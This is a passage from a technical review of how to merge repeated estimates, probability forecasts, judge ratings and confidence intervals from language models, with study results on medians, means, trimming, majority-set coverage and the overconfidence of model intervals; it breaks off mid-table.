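Chuang and colleagues compared the summaries on three sets of questions. MARBLES has 15 questions about how many marbles, sweets or coins fill a container, and the researchers filled the containers to find the answers. FUTURE has 15 questions about figures such as car sales, nearly all for 2024, with an earlier figure in the prompt. ELECPRED asks for Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each US state and Washington, D.C., given the results since 1976. They tested ten models, but only nine on FUTURE, and drew 30 samples per question with a chain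 of thought at temperature 1. The table shows the average relative error for two of the models, as a multiple of the true value.

| Questions | Model | Median | Mode | Mean | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARBLES | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| MARBLES | GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| FUTURE | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| FUTURE | GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
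| ELECPRED | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| ELECPRED | GPT-4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

On the marbles questions, the median had the lowest error for all ten models. The mean was sometimes far off. For GPT-3.5, its average error was 1,588 times the true value, compared with 0.64 times for the median. The median also needed fewer samples. On the other two sets, the median of five samples was more accurate than a majority vote over 30.

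A better summary statistic doesn't make the estimates accurate, though. Answering 0 to every marbles question would give a relative error of 1.00, the same as GPT-4's median. The median guess of students who knew the objects well had an error of 0.57, slightly more than Llama-3.1-70B's. On FUTURE, repeating the earlier figure from the prompt gives an average error of 0.09, about as good as the best medians. The median removed wild answers there but added little forecasting skill.

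The median's advantage over the mean mostly disappeared on ELECPRED, where the estimates are vote shares between 0 and 100%, which leaves less room for outliers. The mean had a lower error than the median for three of the ten models and the same error, to two decimals, for five. No summary could correct an error that the samples shared. Llama-2-7B's median estimates implied 194 electoral votes for Donald Trump, who won 312. The mean implied 191, greedy decoding 176 and the mode 148.

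The median did worse in a follow-up on Germany's 2025 election, in which eight models estimated the Social Democrats' share in each of the 16 states. It had a lower error than the mode for five models, but it beat both the mode and greedy decoding for only one. Most errors were between 0.5 and 1.1 times the true share, far larger than for the American states. The researchers suggest that the models know less about Germany. The samples may also have erred on the same side of the true share. The party's national share fell from about 26% in 2021 to 16% in 2025, so a model that extrapolated from earlier results would have been too high in nearly every sample, and no mean, median or mode of those samples could have been close.

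### Thirty runs on eight estimation tasks

The models in that study are several generations old. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight estimation tasks, with 30 separate runs per model and task. Five were Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a large and uncertain quantity, such as the cost of rebuilding New York's subway. The other three gave a company's past figures without its name and asked for the 2024 value. The models had to answer with one number and a 90% interval, and no explanation. For a fourth comparison, the researchers pooled ten new runs from each model.

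The table shows the relative error in per cent, first for the average single run and then for the mean of the 30 runs.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Three models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average income | 18.8 → 14.3 | 28.6 → 20.4 | 13.0 → 5.8 | 16.3 → 13.0 |
| Rebuilding the subway | 135.2 → 126.3 | 420.6 → 403.1 | 41.6 → 40.7 | 109.5 → 72.1 |
| Restaurant spending | 16.7 → 13.0 | 22.5 → 6.1 | 29.8 → 29.5 | 22.7 → 6.0 |
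| Petrol used by a car in its lifetime | 42.2 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 13.1 | 88.0 → 85.8 | 51.1 → 41.7 |
| Blood donations per day | 20.1 → 9.4 | 17.2 → 1.1 | 64.7 → 54.8 | 34.6 → 15.8 |
| Google share price | 17.6 → 15.0 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 13.9 → 13.8 | 13.3 → 11.0 |
| Amazon share price | 17.7 → 15.9 | 25.9 → 25.6 | 22.6 → 22.6 | 16.9 → 15.0 |
| Disney+ subscribers | 0.9 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.2 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 1.6 → 0.9 |

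Averaging worked best on GPT-5's estimates of blood donations, where the runs fell on both sides of the true number, 40,700 units a day. It cut the error from 20.10% to 9.42%. These two errors imply that U was about 2,200 units and D about 6,000, so averaging reduced the error by twice U.

Averaging did not reduce the error in Claude's estimates of Amazon's share price. The true average for 2024 was $184.63, but Claude's median estimate was $145, with a standard deviation of only $6.61. The error was 22.55% both for a single run and for the mean, because all 30 runs were too low.

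In the results Brenne and Meske report, the mean was closer to the truth than the median in 12 of 21 combinations of model and task, and the median was closer in the other nine. These counts leave out the Disney+ task, where rounding hides the difference. The median's largest advantage was on Gemini's subway estimates, where it was 133% too high and the mean was 403% too high. With these newer models, the median seems to protect against occasional extreme answers but to have no general advantage over the mean.

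Pooling the three models gave the lowest error on only three of the eight tasks. It can help when models err in opposite directions, but its largest success, on the subway task, was partly luck. The pooled estimate was 72% too high, while averaging the three models' separate means would have given one 163% too high. The pool used new runs, which evidently included no estimate as extreme as the one that inflated Gemini's own mean. On the petrol and blood-donation tasks, Gemini alone was far more accurate than the pool.

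### Averaging probability forecasts

A forecast such as "70% likely" is also a number, and the usual measure of its error, the Brier score, is a squared error. The mean of several forecasts therefore always scores at least as well as the average of their individual scores, although a single forecast may do better. If two runs give 0% and 100%, one scores 0 and the other scores 1, which averages 0.5, while their mean forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

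*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the web for evidence before it forecasts. On 498 questions, a single run scored 0.1182 (lower is better), the mean of ten runs 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. Averaging ten runs achieves 90% of the possible gain, so the mean of unlimited runs would score about 0.1135. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten forecasts by GPT-5.1 improved the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417, which implies a limit of about 0.1406. Averaging also made the forecasts more coherent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and averaging reduced the squared departure from this rule by 76%. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that the median of five samples generally did better than one sample on 965 questions.

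How much a user can gain from combining runs depends on how much they vary. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), several models forecast whether cancer trials would be completed, and the typical standard deviation between runs was about 2 percentage points. Averaging can remove a variance of only 0.0004 from such a forecast, while the better models' scores were around 0.1. DeepSeek's model was an exception, with forecasts that jumped between 0 and 100% on 21% of the trials in a subset that it forecast six times. The choice of summary matters a great deal for such forecasts, because the mean falls between the two extremes, while the median of an odd number of runs is still 0 or 100%.

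One can also average the log-odds of the forecasts, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 60%, 90% and 99%, the ordinary mean is 83% and the log-odds mean is 92%, because the log-odds scale gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 100%. A single forecast of exactly 100% would make the result 100%. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested both methods with a forecasting agent whose submitted forecasts had to lie between 2% and 98%. Averaging more runs improved accuracy, up to the five he tried, and the log-odds mean was slightly better than the ordinary mean.

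A related correction multiplies the log-odds of the averaged forecast by a constant, which pushes it away from 50%. With the constant √3, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%. In *AIA Forecaster*, this improved the averaged forecast's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than from averaging ten runs. It helps only if the forecasts are too cautious, and it makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse.

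Having a language model merge the forecasts does not clearly improve on taking their mean. In *AIA Forecaster*, a model that read the ten forecasts and picked the best scored 0.1191, worse than the plain mean. A model that ran new searches to settle the disagreements scored 0.1125, but it was adding evidence as well as merging. Murphy also found in preliminary tests that merging by a language model did worse than the mean.

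### Crowds of different models

Different models make different mistakes, so pooling their forecasts might lower the correlation floor. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* tested this with 15 models that each forecast 254 yes-or-no prediction-market questions once. On the 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, the mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343 (lower is better), and the log-odds mean did worse still. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The models could not search the web, and many of their forecasts were confidently wrong. The log-odds mean amplifies such errors.

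A logistic regression that gave each model its own weight, trained on 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' than to models that were accurate, and nine of the 15 weights were negative. It beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a few large improvements. This method can't be applied to repeated samples from one prompt, because the samples differ only in their content.

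Pooling made little difference with newer models that were closer in ability. The four models in *ForecastGym* (2026) scored 0.219 with the mean and 0.215 with the median, compared with 0.217 for the best single model.

Models can also discuss a question before giving a joint estimate. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into chat groups of three, with up to ten rounds to agree on a number. In one task, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in a photographed jar. The average of the three members' independent estimates was typically off by a factor of 2.8, compared with 2.5 for the number they agreed on.

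The gain disappeared when all three members were copies of the same model. For each of the three models, the number the copies agreed on was no more accurate than the average of their independent estimates, and a statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. The result was the same when the groups rated conference papers from 1 to 10 and the researchers compared the ratings with the conference's decisions. Copies miss the same things, so discussion adds little to their separate answers.

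Averaging the independent answers of the best single model beat mixed groups on the disks, the papers and forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup. But the best model was Google's for the disks and the football and Anthropic's for the papers, so a user would need to test the models on questions with known answers to find out which to rely on.

### Ratings from a model judge

Developers often have a language model rate texts on a scale, for example from 1 to 9, and these ratings vary between calls too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings per text at temperature 0.7 and found that at least one in five differed from the most frequent one. Keeping only the most frequent rating discards information that the mean retains. If one text gets 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8 and another gets 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7, the mode is 7 for both, but the means of 7.4 and 6.8 show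 that the model rated the first text higher on average.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean and the mode on pairs of responses that people had already judged. The mean, which they calculated from the probabilities of the rating tokens instead of from repeated samples, was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The next table shows results on one benchmark, with each response rated separately and without a chain of thought.

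| Model | Mode | Median | Mean | Pairs tied under the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 84.6% | 88.0% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.3% | 35% |

Almost all of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from ties, which earn a judge half a point. On the pairs that the mode left tied, the mean scored 72% with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama. With GPT-4o, these were 17% of all pairs, so raising their score from 50% to 72% adds 3.7 points, nearly all of the 4.0-point gain. The median did little better than the mode because it is also usually a whole number and leaves many ties.

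When GPT-4o wrote a chain of thought before giving its rating, the standard deviation of its rating probabilities fell from 10% of the scale to 4%, because the explanation largely determines the rating. The mean's lead over the mode shrank from 4.0 points to 2.3. Averaging over several different explanations might restore some of the spread, but the researchers used only one per rating.

Averaging repeated samples estimates the mean that can be computed from the token probabilities, but it adds noise and can miss slight preferences entirely. If a model gives a 7 with 97% probability and an 8 with 3%, the mean is 7.03, but ten samples will all be 7 about 74% of the time.

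## Rules for merging several intervals into one

Unlike a single estimate, an interval can be too narrow or too wide as well as too high or too low. A merging rule determines both the position and the width of the merged interval, and rules that sound alike can give very different results. For the intervals [10, 20], [15, 25] and [40, 80], averaging the lower and upper endpoints separately gives [21.7, 41.7], while taking their medians gives [15, 25].

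### Coverage, width and the interval score

An interval's stated confidence is the forecaster's probability that it contains the true value. A 90% interval normally leaves 5% of the probability below its lower endpoint and 5% above its upper one. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time is overconfident.

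Coverage alone is a poor measure because anyone can raise it by widening the intervals. The interval from minus a trillion to a trillion contains the answer to almost any question. Exactly 90% coverage is just as easy to get, by giving that interval for nine questions out of ten and an interval that clearly misses the answer for the tenth.

The interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972, penalises width as well as misses. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, used it to compare merging rules. For an interval [l, u] and a true value y,

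score = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) · max(y − u, 0)

Here α is 1 minus the stated confidence, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the interval misses the true value adds 20 to the score. If the interval is [40, 60] and the true value is 63, the score is 20 for the width plus 20 × 3 for the miss, or 80. If the true value is 50, the score is 20. The wider interval [30, 70] scores 40 in both cases.

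With a penalty of 2/α, an honest interval gets the best expected score. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so lowering the bottom endpoint by one small unit adds one unit of width and reduces the penalty by 20 units whenever the true value lies below the interval. This improves the expected score only if the true value lies there more than 5% of the time. The best 90% interval therefore leaves exactly 5% probability on each side.

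### The rules applied to three intervals

In the formulas below, n is the number of intervals, interval i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, and vᵢ is its weight.

| Rule | Lower endpoint | Upper endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint mean | Σ lᵢ / n | Σ uᵢ / n |
| Weighted mean | Σ vᵢlᵢ / Σ vᵢ | Σ vᵢuᵢ / Σ vᵢ |
| Median | median of the lᵢ | median of the uᵢ |
| Union, with gaps filled | smallest lᵢ | largest uᵢ |
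| Intersection | largest lᵢ | smallest uᵢ |

The weight vᵢ can be the interval's length, uᵢ − lᵢ, its inverse, 1/(uᵢ − lᵢ), or the stated confidence cᵢ. The majority set works differently, since it consists of all points that lie in more than half of the intervals:

{x : the number of intervals with lᵢ ≤ x ≤ uᵢ is greater than n/2}

The next table applies the rules to [10, 20], [15, 25] and [40, 80], treating all three as 90% intervals. For two possible true values, 22 and 30, it shows whether each result contains the value and gives the result's interval score.

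| Rule | Result | Contains 22? | Contains 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint mean | [21.7, 41.7] | yes (20) | yes (20) |
| Weighted by length | [30.8, 60.8] | no (207) | no (47) |
| Weighted by inverse length | [15.6, 28.9] | yes (13) | no (36) |
| Median | [15, 25] | yes (10) | no (110) |
| Union, with gaps filled | [10, 80] | yes (70) | yes (70) |
| Intersection | empty | no | no |
| Majority set | [15, 20] | no (45) | no (205) |

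The union is two separate pieces, [10, 25] and [40, 80], and does not contain 30. Filling the gap gives a single interval, often called the envelope. The intersection is empty because the first interval ends at 20 and the third starts at 40. The majority set can also be empty or consist of several pieces. For [0, 10], [20, 30] and [0, 30], the majority set is [0, 10] and [20, 30].

Weighting by length gives the widest interval two thirds of the weight, and weighting by inverse length gives it one ninth. Inverse length is a sensible weight if narrow intervals come from better knowledge, but if they don't, it gives overconfident answers more weight. An interval of zero length would also get infinite weight.

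Weighting by stated confidence makes no difference if every interval has the same confidence level. If the levels differ, the result is hard to interpret. For a bell curve, a 50% interval of [40, 60] and a 90% interval of about [26, 74] express the same belief, yet the second would get 1.8 times the weight. It is also unclear what confidence level their average should have.

Whatever the true value is, the endpoint mean's interval score is never worse than the average score of the intervals that went into it, because the score is a convex function of the endpoints. If the true value is 22, the three intervals score 50, 10 and 400, an average of 153, while the endpoint mean scores 20. It can still do worse than the best single interval, which here is [15, 25] with a score of 10. It also does badly if the two intervals that roughly agree are right. If the true value is 18, the endpoint mean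 misses it and scores 93, while the median and the majority set both contain it.

### Averaging endpoints or probabilities

A 90% interval can also stand for a whole probability distribution, such as a bell curve with 5% of its probability beyond each endpoint. Let Fᵢ(x) be the probability that source i gives to values up to x, and Fᵢ⁻¹(p) the value that has probability p below it. There are then two ways to average:

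averaging probabilities: F(x) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(x)

averaging endpoints: F⁻¹(p) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ⁻¹(p)

For a 90% interval, the second formula with p = 0.05 and p = 0.95 gives the mean of the endpoints. Suppose one source gives [10, 20] and another gives [40, 50]. Averaging the endpoints gives [25, 35], which overlaps neither interval. If each interval is represented by a bell curve, averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks, whose 90% interval is about [11, 49]. Averaging the endpoints amounts to treating the disagreement as error that will cancel, while averaging the probabilities keeps it in the result as uncertainty.

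Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that both methods give a distribution with the same mean, but that averaging endpoints gives the lower variance. If the sources have means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ,

variance after averaging probabilities = average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

For bell curves, averaging endpoints gives a standard deviation equal to the average σᵢ. Averaging probabilities gives a variance equal to the average σᵢ² plus the variance of the means, so its standard deviation is at least as large, because the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average. For the three example intervals, averaging endpoints gives a standard deviation of 6.1 and a 90% interval of [21.7, 41.7], while averaging probabilities gives a standard deviation of 21.5 and a 90% interval of [11.8, 72.6].

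The probability average has the higher variance, but its interval can be narrower. Suppose 29 sources give 90% intervals of [10, 20] and one gives [0, 1000]. The outlier shifts the endpoint mean to [9.7, 52.7]. Averaging probabilities gives about [10.0, 21.3], because the outlier has only a thirtieth of the probability, less than the 5% that a 90% interval leaves out at each end.

Which method is better depends largely on whether the sources are overconfident. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) explains that averaging probabilities tends to give intervals that are too wide when the individual distributions are well calibrated. If they are too narrow, the extra width corrects for that.

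The evidence on averaging endpoints is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues' results on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation favoured it, while studies of electricity prices have found evidence both for and against it. The clearest evidence against it comes from expert judgements. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies in which experts estimated uncertain quantities, and in 28 of them a statistical test rejected the accuracy of the averaged distribution at the 5% level.

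Taylor and Meng propose averaging the curves along slanted lines, as a compromise between endpoint averaging, which is horizontal, and probability averaging, which is vertical. Choosing the best angle requires past forecasts with known outcomes. Taking the median instead of the average removes this choice when the number of distributions is odd, because the median curve is then the same in every direction.

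### Trimming the endpoints

The width of the endpoint mean is exactly the average width of the input intervals. If all the intervals are too narrow, their mean is also too narrow, although its centre may be closer to the truth. Trimming changes the width by dropping some endpoints before averaging the rest.

*Interior trimming* drops the highest lower endpoints and the lowest upper endpoints, which widens the result and suits overconfident sources. *Exterior trimming* drops the lowest lower endpoints and the highest upper endpoints, which narrows the result and suits sources whose intervals are too wide. *Symmetric trimming* aims to remove outliers by dropping the same number of values from both ends of the list of lower endpoints and the list of upper endpoints. It has no consistent effect on the width.

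With three intervals, one can drop one value from each list, or two for symmetric trimming:

| Trimming | Lower endpoints kept | Upper endpoints kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 15, 40 | 20, 25, 80 | [21.7, 41.7] |
| Interior | 10, 15 | 25, 80 | [12.5, 52.5] |
| Exterior | 15, 40 | 20, 25 | 27.5 and 22.5 |
| Symmetric | 15 | 25 | [15, 25] |

In this example, exterior trimming puts the lower endpoint above the upper one. In *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) replaced both endpoints with their average in such cases, which would give a zero-width interval at 25 here. When as many values as possible are trimmed, interior trimming gives the envelope and symmetric trimming gives the median.

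### What worked for people and statistical models

Park and Budescu (2015) studied 80% and 90% intervals that volunteers gave for general-knowledge questions and for financial and economic quantities. Taylor and Taylor (2020) report that trimming beat both the endpoint mean and the median in that study, and that symmetric trimming beat asymmetric trimming.

In *Combining Interval Forecasts*, Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017) compared merging rules on forecasts that professionals, including employees of a brokerage firm, made in their own fields. Exterior trimming did very well on some of the data, but no rule was best on all of it. The ranking depended on how overconfident the forecasters were and how strongly their forecasts depended on each other. Simulations gave similar results.

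Grushka-Cockayne and Jose (2020) merged 95% intervals from statistical forecasts of the 100,000 data series in the M4 forecasting competition. The median and interior trimming did best overall.

The largest comparison on a single subject is of forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Taylor and Taylor (2022) merged one- to four-week-ahead forecasts from up to 60 models for the country, its 50 states and Washington, D.C. They scored the merged 95% intervals over 74 weeks for new weekly deaths and 78 weeks for cumulative deaths. The table shows how much better or worse each rule scored than the endpoint mean.

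| Rule | Weekly deaths | Cumulative deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +8% | +65% |
| Symmetric trimming | +7% | +60% |
| Interior trimming | +5% | +46% |
| Exterior trimming | −3% | +5% |
| Envelope | −223% | −46% |
| Weighted by past accuracy | +12% | +32% |

The researchers attribute the median's large lead on cumulative deaths to outlying forecasts. When they scored intervals at 11 confidence levels together with the median forecast, the median rule was 9% better than the mean in the first half of the period and 66% better in the second. The success of interior trimming suggests that many of the models' 95% intervals were also too narrow. The envelope would also correct that, but a single very wide or misplaced interval among dozens would make it enormous.

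The ranking changed over time. In the 2020 paper, which covered the first months of the pandemic, the median scored 52% better than the mean in states with fewer than 1,000 deaths. It scored 15% worse than the mean for the national total and the four hardest-hit states.

Weighting by past accuracy was the best rule for merging forecasts of weekly deaths. It gives each model a weight inversely proportional to its average past interval score. This requires a separate track record for each source, which repeated samples from one prompt don't have.

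### The majority set's coverage guarantee

None of these comparisons shows how often a merged interval will contain the truth on new questions. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) give a guarantee for the majority set in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*. They assume that each of K sets contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, but the sets may depend on each other in any way.

The proof takes only a few steps. On average, a share of at most α of the sets miss the true value. The majority set misses it only when at least half of the sets do. That can happen at most 2α of the time, because otherwise the average share of misses would exceed α. Therefore

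coverage of the majority set ≥ 1 − 2α

Merging 90% intervals this way guarantees only 80% coverage, and a user who wants a guarantee of 90% has to merge 95% intervals. With an odd number of sets the guarantee is slightly stronger, 1 − 2αK/(K + 1), which is 85% for three 90% intervals. Actual coverage depends on how the misses coincide:

| Three intervals with 90% coverage each | Coverage of the majority set |
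|---|---|
| Misses always come in pairs (worst case) | 85% |
| All three intervals identical | 90% |
| Misses independent of each other | 97.2% |

The guarantee also holds for the median rule, because the median interval always contains the whole majority set. Any point in more than half of the intervals is at or above more than half of the lower endpoints and at or below more than half of the upper endpoints, so it lies between the median lower endpoint and the median upper endpoint.

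Gasparin and Ramdas also show that the majority set of several intervals is never longer than the longest of them, and never more than twice their average length. It can still be longer than the average. If three nested intervals have lengths of 10, 8 and 3, the majority set has a length of 8, while picking one at random gives an average length of 7.

The required share of the sets can also differ from one half. Keeping the points that lie in more than a share τ of the sets guarantees coverage of 1 − α/(1 − τ), so a stricter threshold gives a smaller set and a weaker guarantee. Drawing τ at random between 0 and 1, independently of the sets, restores the guarantee to 1 − α. But someone could repeat the draw until they got a convenient result, so Gasparin and Ramdas recommend random thresholds only for automated systems.

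The user can give sets different weights in the vote but must fix the weights before seeing the sets. This rules out weighting by length or inverse length, even though giving narrow intervals more weight would be attractive.

The most important assumption is that the sets have the coverage they claim. If they don't, the guaranteed coverage of the majority set becomes 1 minus twice their actual average miss rate. When 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, the guaranteed coverage is only 20%, and when they contain it 50% of the time, it is zero. Below 50%, voting can reduce coverage, as in the jury theorem. For example, three independent intervals with 40% coverage each have a majority set with only 35% coverage. Overconfident intervals therefore need widening before the vote, for example using past questions whose answers are known.

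### Results that need independent sources

The 1 − 2α guarantee allows for the correlated errors of samples from one model, but several more favourable results do not.

For independent sets, Gasparin and Ramdas give a stricter voting rule that keeps the original coverage. With ten independent 90% intervals, the rule keeps the points that lie in at least eight of them, and the result has 93% coverage. They warn that the rule requires a fixed true value, because the sets' hits and misses are no longer independent if the true value varies. The true value varies whenever a user measures coverage over many questions.

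Suppose a model's intervals always contain the truth on 80% of questions and do so half of the time on the other 20%. Average coverage is again 90%, but merging ten samples gives very different results from merging ten independent intervals:

| Points kept | Independent intervals | Samples from this model |
|---|---|---|
| In at least 6 of 10 (majority set) | 99.8% | 87.5% |
| In at least 8 of 10 | 93.0% | 81.1% |

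The stricter rule's coverage is well below 90%. The majority set also has lower coverage than a single sample, though still above its guaranteed 80%.

The median has a similar limitation. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves that taking the median gives better calibrated probabilities (ones that match reality more closely) than averaging probabilities does, but only for experts who are independent and individually well calibrated.

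The studies of people and statistical models did not assume that their sources were fully independent, since all the COVID-19 models used much the same death counts. But those sources differed in method and often in knowledge, while samples from one model share both. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, concludes that merging is unlikely to help when all the forecasts come from similar methods and the same information.

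Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, used interval rules such as trimming and probability averaging to merge forecasts from up to 90 methods for predicting large daily losses on stock indices. Both rules did well with all 90 methods, but a pool of six methods chosen to be as different as possible gave more accurate forecasts.

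## What merging does to a language model's overconfident intervals

Language models tend to give intervals that are too narrow for their stated confidence. Averaging the endpoints of several samples produces an interval with the samples' average width, so it can improve only the interval's position. For example, the samples [82, 102], [95, 115] and [108, 128] average to [95, 115]. This interval contains a true value of 100, as do two of the samples, but misses a true value of 90, which only the first sample contains.

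With many samples, averaging endpoints works much like a majority vote. The averaged interval usually contains the true answer when most of the sampled intervals do and misses it when most of them miss, so averaging can raise or lower coverage. The union raises coverage on both kinds of question, but does so by widening the interval.

### How overconfident the intervals are

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from school science contests whose answers are powers of ten. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is 10¹³. The researchers asked three small commercial models for intervals at several confidence levels. The 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at a stated 90%, 59% at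 95% and 64% at 99%.

Newer models are still overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, and gave them a tool for searching older news articles. The models' 90% intervals covered the true value 79.1% of the time for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 61.5% for the worst, DeepSeek v3.2. Even with 79.1% coverage, the majority set would be guaranteed only 58% coverage.

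Coverage was far lower when Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models for population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the true values from raw data, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in print. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Average coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

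Longer reasoning does not reliably improve coverage. It had no consistent effect in Hobor and colleagues' tests, and in Qin and Andriushchenko's, going from low to high reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but left GPT-5.1's about the same. Stating a confidence level in the prompt does help. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt didn't specify one. The newer models also widened their intervals when the prompt asked for a higher confidence level, though not by enough.

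Neither study merged repeated intervals, and Hobor and colleagues say repeated queries might change their results. Unlike a language model's overconfident intervals, averaged intervals from the statistical methods in the M4 competition were mostly too wide, according to *CALQA* (2026), a paper about choosing combinations of forecasts.

### Merging three or nine intervals

The most detailed test of merging repeated intervals is in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* by Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025). They collected questions with numerical answers from three sources: 3,262 about company finances from FinQA, 2,058 from medical exams and 1,606 from MMLU. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini for intervals at five confidence levels, five times each. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's coverage without a chain of thought.

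| Stated confidence | FinQA | Medical | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.0% | 60.4% | 68.9% |
| 70% | 16.1% | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| 80% | 18.3% | 60.6% | 68.1% |
| 90% | 19.0% | 60.4% | 68.2% |
| 95% | 21.1% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

Coverage barely changed with the stated confidence level. On the medical questions, the model was well calibrated at 60% and badly overconfident at 95% because it gave similar intervals at both levels. GPT-3.5-turbo's coverage varied just as little, averaging 6.5% on FinQA, 48.3% on the medical questions and 59.4% on MMLU. A chain of thought raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage on MMLU from 68.0% to 80.5% but slightly lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's.

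Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between stated confidence and interval length. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage because the answers range from fractions to trillions, so a few enormous intervals can dominate a correlation of raw lengths. Relative to the size of the numbers, the intervals were longest on FinQA and shortest on MMLU. So the models did give wider intervals on harder sets of questions, even though they didn't follow the instruction about confidence.

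The researchers then merged GPT-4o-mini's intervals. In one test they combined three samples with the same stated confidence, and in the other they combined nine samples with mixed confidence levels. They repeated the random selection of samples ten times.

| Rule | FinQA | Medical | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single interval | 18.3% | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| Endpoint mean of 3 | 18.7% | 56.5% | 65.2% |
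| Weighted by length, 3 | 19.5% | 56.0% | 58.4% |
| Weighted by inverse length, 3 | 17.0% | 51.1% | 46.7% |
| Union of 3, gaps filled | 33.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| Endpoint mean of 9 | 19.2% | 53.2% | 61.8% |
| Weighted by stated confidence, 9 | 19.6% | 52.8% | 61.2% |
| Union of 9, gaps filled | 55.0% | 81.8% | 84.6% |

Averaging made coverage slightly better on FinQA and worse on the other two sets, where averaging nine samples gave worse coverage than averaging three. This may be because many exam answers are small whole numbers, such as the three doses of a typhoid vaccine in one of the paper's examples. If the samples for that question are [3, 3], [3, 3] and [4, 6], their average is about [3.3, 4.0], which excludes the correct answer even though two of the three samples gave it exactly. The median would return [3, 3], but Bahaj and colleagues did not test it.

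Intervals of zero length may also have caused the length-based weights to fail. Weighting by inverse length fails if even one sample has zero length, because its weight is infinite. If the program counted the failed calculation as a miss, each extra sample would add another chance of a miss, and coverage on MMLU fell from 46.7% with three samples to 33.9% with nine. Weighting by length fails only when every sample has zero length, which is less likely with nine samples than with three, and coverage with this method rose from 58.4% to 62.3%.

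Only the union clearly raised coverage, and even the union of nine intervals stayed below 85%. The modest gain from three samples shows that they share much of their error. If three medical intervals, each with 60.3% coverage, missed independently, at least one would contain the answer 93.7% of the time, but their union reached only 70.6%. On MMLU, the same calculation gives 96.7%, while the measured coverage was 76.1%.

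The union's gain could also come entirely from its extra width. Bahaj and colleagues do not report an interval score, and their measures of length cover only single intervals. Suppose a union adds 10 units of width to every 90% interval and turns a tenth of them from misses into hits. The extra width adds 10 to the score on every question, and removing a miss subtracts 20 for each unit by which the true value lay outside the interval. If nothing else changes, the average score improves only if the removed misses averaged more than 5 units. A fair test would compare the union with single intervals stretched to the same average width.

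### Refining and misleading the model

Bahaj and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini merge the intervals itself. The prompt presented three samples as answers from a group of people, with their confidence levels. The model had to choose the most likely interval and then propose a better one.

| Interval | FinQA | Medical | MMLU |
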